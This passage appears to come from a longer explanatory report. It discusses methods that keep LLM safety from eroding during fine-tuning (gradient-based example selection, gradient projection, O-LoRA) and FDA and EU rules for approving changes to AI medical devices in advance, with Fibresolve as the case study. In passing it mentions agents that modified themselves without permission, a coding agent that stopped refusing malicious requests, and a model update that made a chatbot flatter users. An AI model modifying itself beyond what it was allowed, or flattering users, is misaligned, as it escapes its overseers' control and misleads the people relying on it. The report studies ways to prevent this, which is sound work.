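Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖

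Here xᵢ is the question, yᵢ the desired answer, L the loss and θ the model's weights. The push is strong when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. Suppose the question is whether a whale is a fish or a mammal, and the desired answer is just "Mammal". A chatbot that normally replies in full sentences would probably start with "A whale is", so it gives "Mammal" a low probability as the first word. Training on this example pushes it strongly away from its usual way of answering.

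The method first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, which leaves about 68 per cent. It then measures the gradient for each remaining example and trains only on those closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the batch. Bach and colleagues tried this on three small models, training each on general instructions, then school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. At each stage, they tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses, with accuracy on the last three tasks in brackets.

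| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.7% (59.1%) | 44.2% (46.5%) | 16.6% (54.2%) |
| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% (58.9%) | 31.9% (46.8%) | 11.8% (55.0%) |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% (60.9%) | 18.3% (46.4%) | 6.0% (58.1%) |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% (55.7%) | 23.3% (47.9%) | 6.8% (58.8%) |

Random selection helped a little, so training on less data explains part of the benefit, but choosing by gradient helped much more. It cut harmful responses by more than half on every model, while accuracy changed little for Llama and improved somewhat for the other two. It also limited forgetting. Qwen3's maths score fell from 76.6 to 44.1 per cent after ordinary training on medical questions, but only from 69.9 to 67.4 per cent after training on the selected examples.

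Safety still declined from its level before any of this training, when Qwen2.5 gave harmful responses to 2.1 per cent of the requests and Llama to 3.2 per cent. The results also varied widely between stages, so an operator can't rely on the averages after each update. Measuring the gradients made training about 50 per cent slower, but it doesn't slow the model in use.

Bach and colleagues think that examples with large gradients undo safety training because that training makes a relatively small change to a model already shaped by far more text. In support, they found that models trained on such examples ended up closer to their state before safety training. Limiting the size of each gradient wasn't enough, since Qwen2.5 still gave harmful responses 31.2 per cent of the time. The gradient's direction seems to matter as well as its size, but their direct measurements of direction showed only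 modest correlations.

The examples with large gradients were often classification tasks and questions with short answers. They averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those with moderate gradients. The method is therefore less attractive for an operator who wants short answers, because the filter may remove the examples that would teach a model to give them. Training on examples with small gradients was safer still, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

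### Projecting updates away from what must be kept

The other method keeps the training examples but changes the direction of each update. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it for the reverse problem, that safety training can make a model less capable. They first calculated gradients on small sets of examples that represent general abilities, such as reasoning and truthfulness, to find the directions in which changing the weights would affect those abilities most. They then removed any movement along these directions from each safety update.

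With a single protected direction u, of length 1, and a safety gradient g, the formula is

g′ = g − (g · u)u

Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient g is (3, 4), and the protected direction is (1, 0). The projected gradient g′ is then (0, 4). An update along g′ changes only the second weight, so to a first approximation the protected ability stays the same. But safety improves more slowly, because for a small step the reduction in the safety loss is proportional to g · g′, which is 16, compared with 25 without the projection.

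The protection is only approximate because the important directions change as the weights change. If a model has two weights, x and y, and the loss for the protected ability is x + y², the gradient at x = y = 0 is (1, 0), so changing y seems harmless. One step of 0.1 along y raises the loss by 0.01, but ten such steps in the same direction raise it by 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate the protected directions at regular intervals, which takes extra computation but avoids replaying large amounts of old data.

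The researchers tested the method with two stages of safety training, one on example answers and one on preferences between answers. The average gain across tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness rose from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. An average can hide a loss on one of these measures, so an operator would need to check each separately. They don't claim that the method guarantees safety or ability.

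An operator who wants to protect safety while teaching new tasks could reverse the roles, by calculating the protected directions from examples of proper refusals and removing them from each task update. Sun and colleagues didn't test this. The closest evidence is the O-LoRA result in the last row of the previous table. O-LoRA learns each new task through weight changes at right angles to those for earlier tasks. It reduced harmful responses on all three models and made training only 3 per cent slower, so it added much less training time than selecting examples by gradient. But on Qwen2.5 it also lowered accuracy, and the model's maths score fell from 61.8 to 40.4 per cent during the final stage of training.

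Both approaches were tested on training data that people had chosen, so they may work less well for a model that makes up its own tasks. They also can't help when an agent changes through its memory, tools or workflow, because there is no training update to filter or project. The coding agent that stopped refusing nearly half of the malicious requests, for example, had the same weights throughout.

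## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

The agents that Shao and colleagues tested changed themselves without asking permission. In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. This approach suits a hip implant better than a program that could improve whenever its maker collects more scans.

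In 2019 the FDA proposed a compromise called a predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress wrote it into law. The device's maker describes the changes it intends to make, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each change, the reason for it and how often the maker expects to make it. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users shows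 why the combination matters, since each change had looked beneficial separately. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

A plan might let the maker retrain a program on new scans, make it work with images from another brand of scanner, or adapt it to a group of patients it previously had little data on. The plan can't give the device a new intended use, and the FDA wants it to include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. A maker that departs significantly from its plan probably needs new permission, and the FDA can seize devices sold without it.

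The guidance covers both locked devices, which change only when the maker releases a new version, and continuously learning devices, which update themselves without a person approving each update. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. The doctor's range of settings for the insulin calculator was a limit of this kind.

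A maker can also adapt the device to one hospital or patient instead of releasing the same change everywhere. If a hospital's scanner makes lungs look slightly brighter, for example, the maker could retrain the program for that hospital alone, but the plan would have to state which local conditions justify a separate version. Local versions are harder to test, because a small hospital may have few suitable cases, and results from other hospitals are weaker evidence about its version.

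If a new version fails its test, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The insulin-dosing algorithm behaved similarly when it returned "no solution found". But the maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong file, but it adds to the risk from repeated testing.

The FDA also expects the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. This helps prevent a slow decline, which could go unnoticed in a coding agent if its operator compared each update only with the previous one.

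### One device and its plan

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. It checks them for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors find IPF hard to distinguish from some 200 related diseases. Fibresolve reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Lung specialists are supposed to combine this result with other evidence, and they can't use it to rule the disease out.

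The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the test that led to the device's first authorisation. Of 300 patients, 83 had the disease. Fibresolve flagged 41 per cent of those 83 (its sensitivity) and left 87 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). Five experts who worked from the patients' charts, without biopsy results, had a sensitivity of only 13 per cent but a specificity of 96 per cent. The experts had followed stricter criteria than doctors use today, and the scans dated from 2005 to 2018. The FDA concluded that Fibresolve offered "a small probable benefit" and required Imvaria to study its performance on modern scans after it went on sale.

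In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a change plan for Imvaria's Fibresolve. Under the plan, Imvaria may redesign the model, train it on new data, or add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and breathing test results. Each new version must perform no worse than the one before, within a statistical margin, and Imvaria must judge it by the same standards as in the original test. The FDA's public summary omits the size of the margin, the procedure after a failed test, and how Imvaria will tell users about changes. The FDA's general guidance is the best available account of the last two.

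Imvaria has since used the plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Imvaria, describe a second version of Fibresolve. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, version 2 uses only the old model. The researchers date the plan to the device's original authorisation, but the FDA's documents show that Imvaria added it later.

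To pass, version 2 had to meet this condition for sensitivity and again for specificity:

lower bound of (new − old) > −10 percentage points

The researchers calculated the bound by drawing patients from the test group at random, 3,000 times over, and checking how much the difference varied.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
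| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. In the published figures, the two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients and version 2 was right about six more, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. Its compatibility score by Bansal and colleagues' measure is 220/222, or 0.99, compared with 0.40 to 0.76 for the classifiers they retrained. A specialist who had learned when to trust version 1 could therefore rely on nearly all of that experience. The score is probably this high because version 2 still contains the old model.

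The improvement is less certain. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the gains as modest and not statistically significant.

The margin is also generous. With results this variable, version 2 could have passed with a sensitivity four points lower than version 1's, which would have meant missing about a tenth of the patients that version 1 caught. Such losses could add up over several updates. Each version must also show a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent. This limits the total decline, but a device at the lower limit for sensitivity would miss seven in ten patients with the condition.

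Imvaria tested both versions on the same 300 patients. This makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients can't favour one version. But the test can't show how well either version works on modern scanners, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't an independent validation. If Imvaria tries many later versions on these patients, a poor one may eventually pass by chance.

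A plan can also carry forward weaknesses in the original test. The FDA had disagreed with how Imvaria set its original goals. Imvaria compared the device's sensitivity with that of the cautious experts, and its specificity with a fixed threshold of 80 per cent. Each comparison favoured the device. The FDA still authorised Fibresolve on the evidence as a whole, and the plan now applies the standards of that first test to new versions.

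### How many devices have plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4 per cent, had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers to using the plans were still unknown. The low number may be partly because the FDA didn't finish its guidance until December 2024.

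Public documents listed the planned changes for 90 per cent of the plans, described the testing protocol for 83 per cent and assessed the effects of the changes for 72 per cent. They explained how the maker would notify users of updates for 74 per cent of the plans, so doctors can't find this out from the documents for the remaining plans, including Fibresolve's.

The FDA evidently wants makers to use predetermined change control plans rather than be exempted from review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that the agency recently refused such an exemption for programs that help radiologists detect disease, and reaffirmed the plans as its preferred way to manage changes after sale.

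### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

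*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. It's unclear whether a maker could write only that it will retrain its program on new scans, or would have to specify the hospitals, the number of scans and the pass mark. The more detailed version would tell users and regulators far more about what to expect. The paper also calls the FDA's plan the most developed model from outside the EU, so a maker that already has such a plan could reuse much of it.

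Article 15 of the Act requires the providers of high-risk systems that learn after sale to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Suppose a program wrongly suggests lung fibrosis in a certain kind of patient, and some doctors accept the suggestion. If the maker then retrains the program on those doctors' diagnoses, the program's mistakes will count as correct answers. One safeguard is to use evidence that doesn't depend on the program, such as the surgical tissue that was available for 94.7 per cent of patients in Fibresolve's test.

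*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed makers' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

### Objections to approving changes early

A maker can plan only for changes it can foresee. For example, the guidelines for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis changed in 2022, after Imvaria had completed Fibresolve's original study. A change outside the plan goes through the FDA's ordinary review. This limits what a maker can change without further review, but it can be slow. The FDA took 130 days to clear Fibresolve with its plan (FDA, 2025), and a device that has started to make more mistakes may need a repair sooner.

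A device can also get worse without being modified, because the patients or scanners it is used with have changed. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft FDA guidance from 2025 on monitoring deployed devices for this kind of drift. A plan can list drift as a reason to retrain, so the maker doesn't have to foresee why the data will change, as long as retraining is the right remedy.

Tests may also miss problems that affect particular groups of patients. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures show that review before sale misses some faults, but not whether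 AI devices do worse than others.

Fibresolve's results varied between groups too. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions caught only 11.8 per cent of those with the disease, so the new inputs didn't help with probably the hardest group. About 86 per cent of the 300 patients were White. If the disease was equally common among the other 43 or so, about twelve of them had it, and one more missed case would lower the sensitivity for that group by about eight percentage points.

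The FDA asks makers to use test data that represent the intended patients by age, sex, race and disease severity, and to take the data from several sites. This helps with large groups of patients, but for small groups, makers need either many more patients in the test or careful monitoring after release. That is one reason the study of modern scans that the FDA required from Imvaria remains important even though version 2 passed its test.

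Finally, users may not notice an update. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, state that the device uses machine learning and has a change plan. After an update, the maker should describe what it changed, which data it used and how well the device now performs. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* adds that users need this information before and after a change.

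Of the plans with a published method of notification, 70 per cent relied at least partly on labelling or instructions, 33 per cent on messages in the program, 30 per cent on direct correspondence and 18 per cent on release notes. A busy doctor could miss a revised manual. She is more likely to notice a message beside the result, especially if it names the kinds of cases that have changed. Even then, she may take time to adjust, as the players did when their adviser began to make new errors.

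### What general-purpose agents could borrow

An operator could use much of this procedure without a regulator. Before updating a mail assistant, for example, it could write down the permitted changes and set the pass marks. It could then compare each new version with both the original and the one before it, record failures, and publish a version history. As with Fibresolve, it could also keep the old model as a fallback for cases that lack the information the new one needs.

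Testing a general-purpose agent would be much harder than testing Fibresolve, which answers one question with one of two results. Tissue samples or later events usually show whether Fibresolve was right. An agent might draft a contract and then edit a program, and people may disagree about whether it did either well. A test could cover only a small part of its work. The rule against new intended uses would also do little to limit an agent whose operator sells it as able to do almost anything.

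Some agents change in ways that nobody could list beforehand. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an FDA plan doesn't permit unrestricted self-directed learning or replacement of the model. An agent that writes its own tools would need that permission. Giving each user a separate memory raises another problem. It in effect creates a local version of the agent for each person, and very few users have enough past cases to test their version properly.

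An operator can still write a plan for the parts of an agent that have a narrow job and a clear measure of success. A shop might let its customer-service agent learn from ratings how to word replies, and test it each week against the original version. The rule for granting refunds would stay outside the plan, so the agent couldn't change it without a person's approval.
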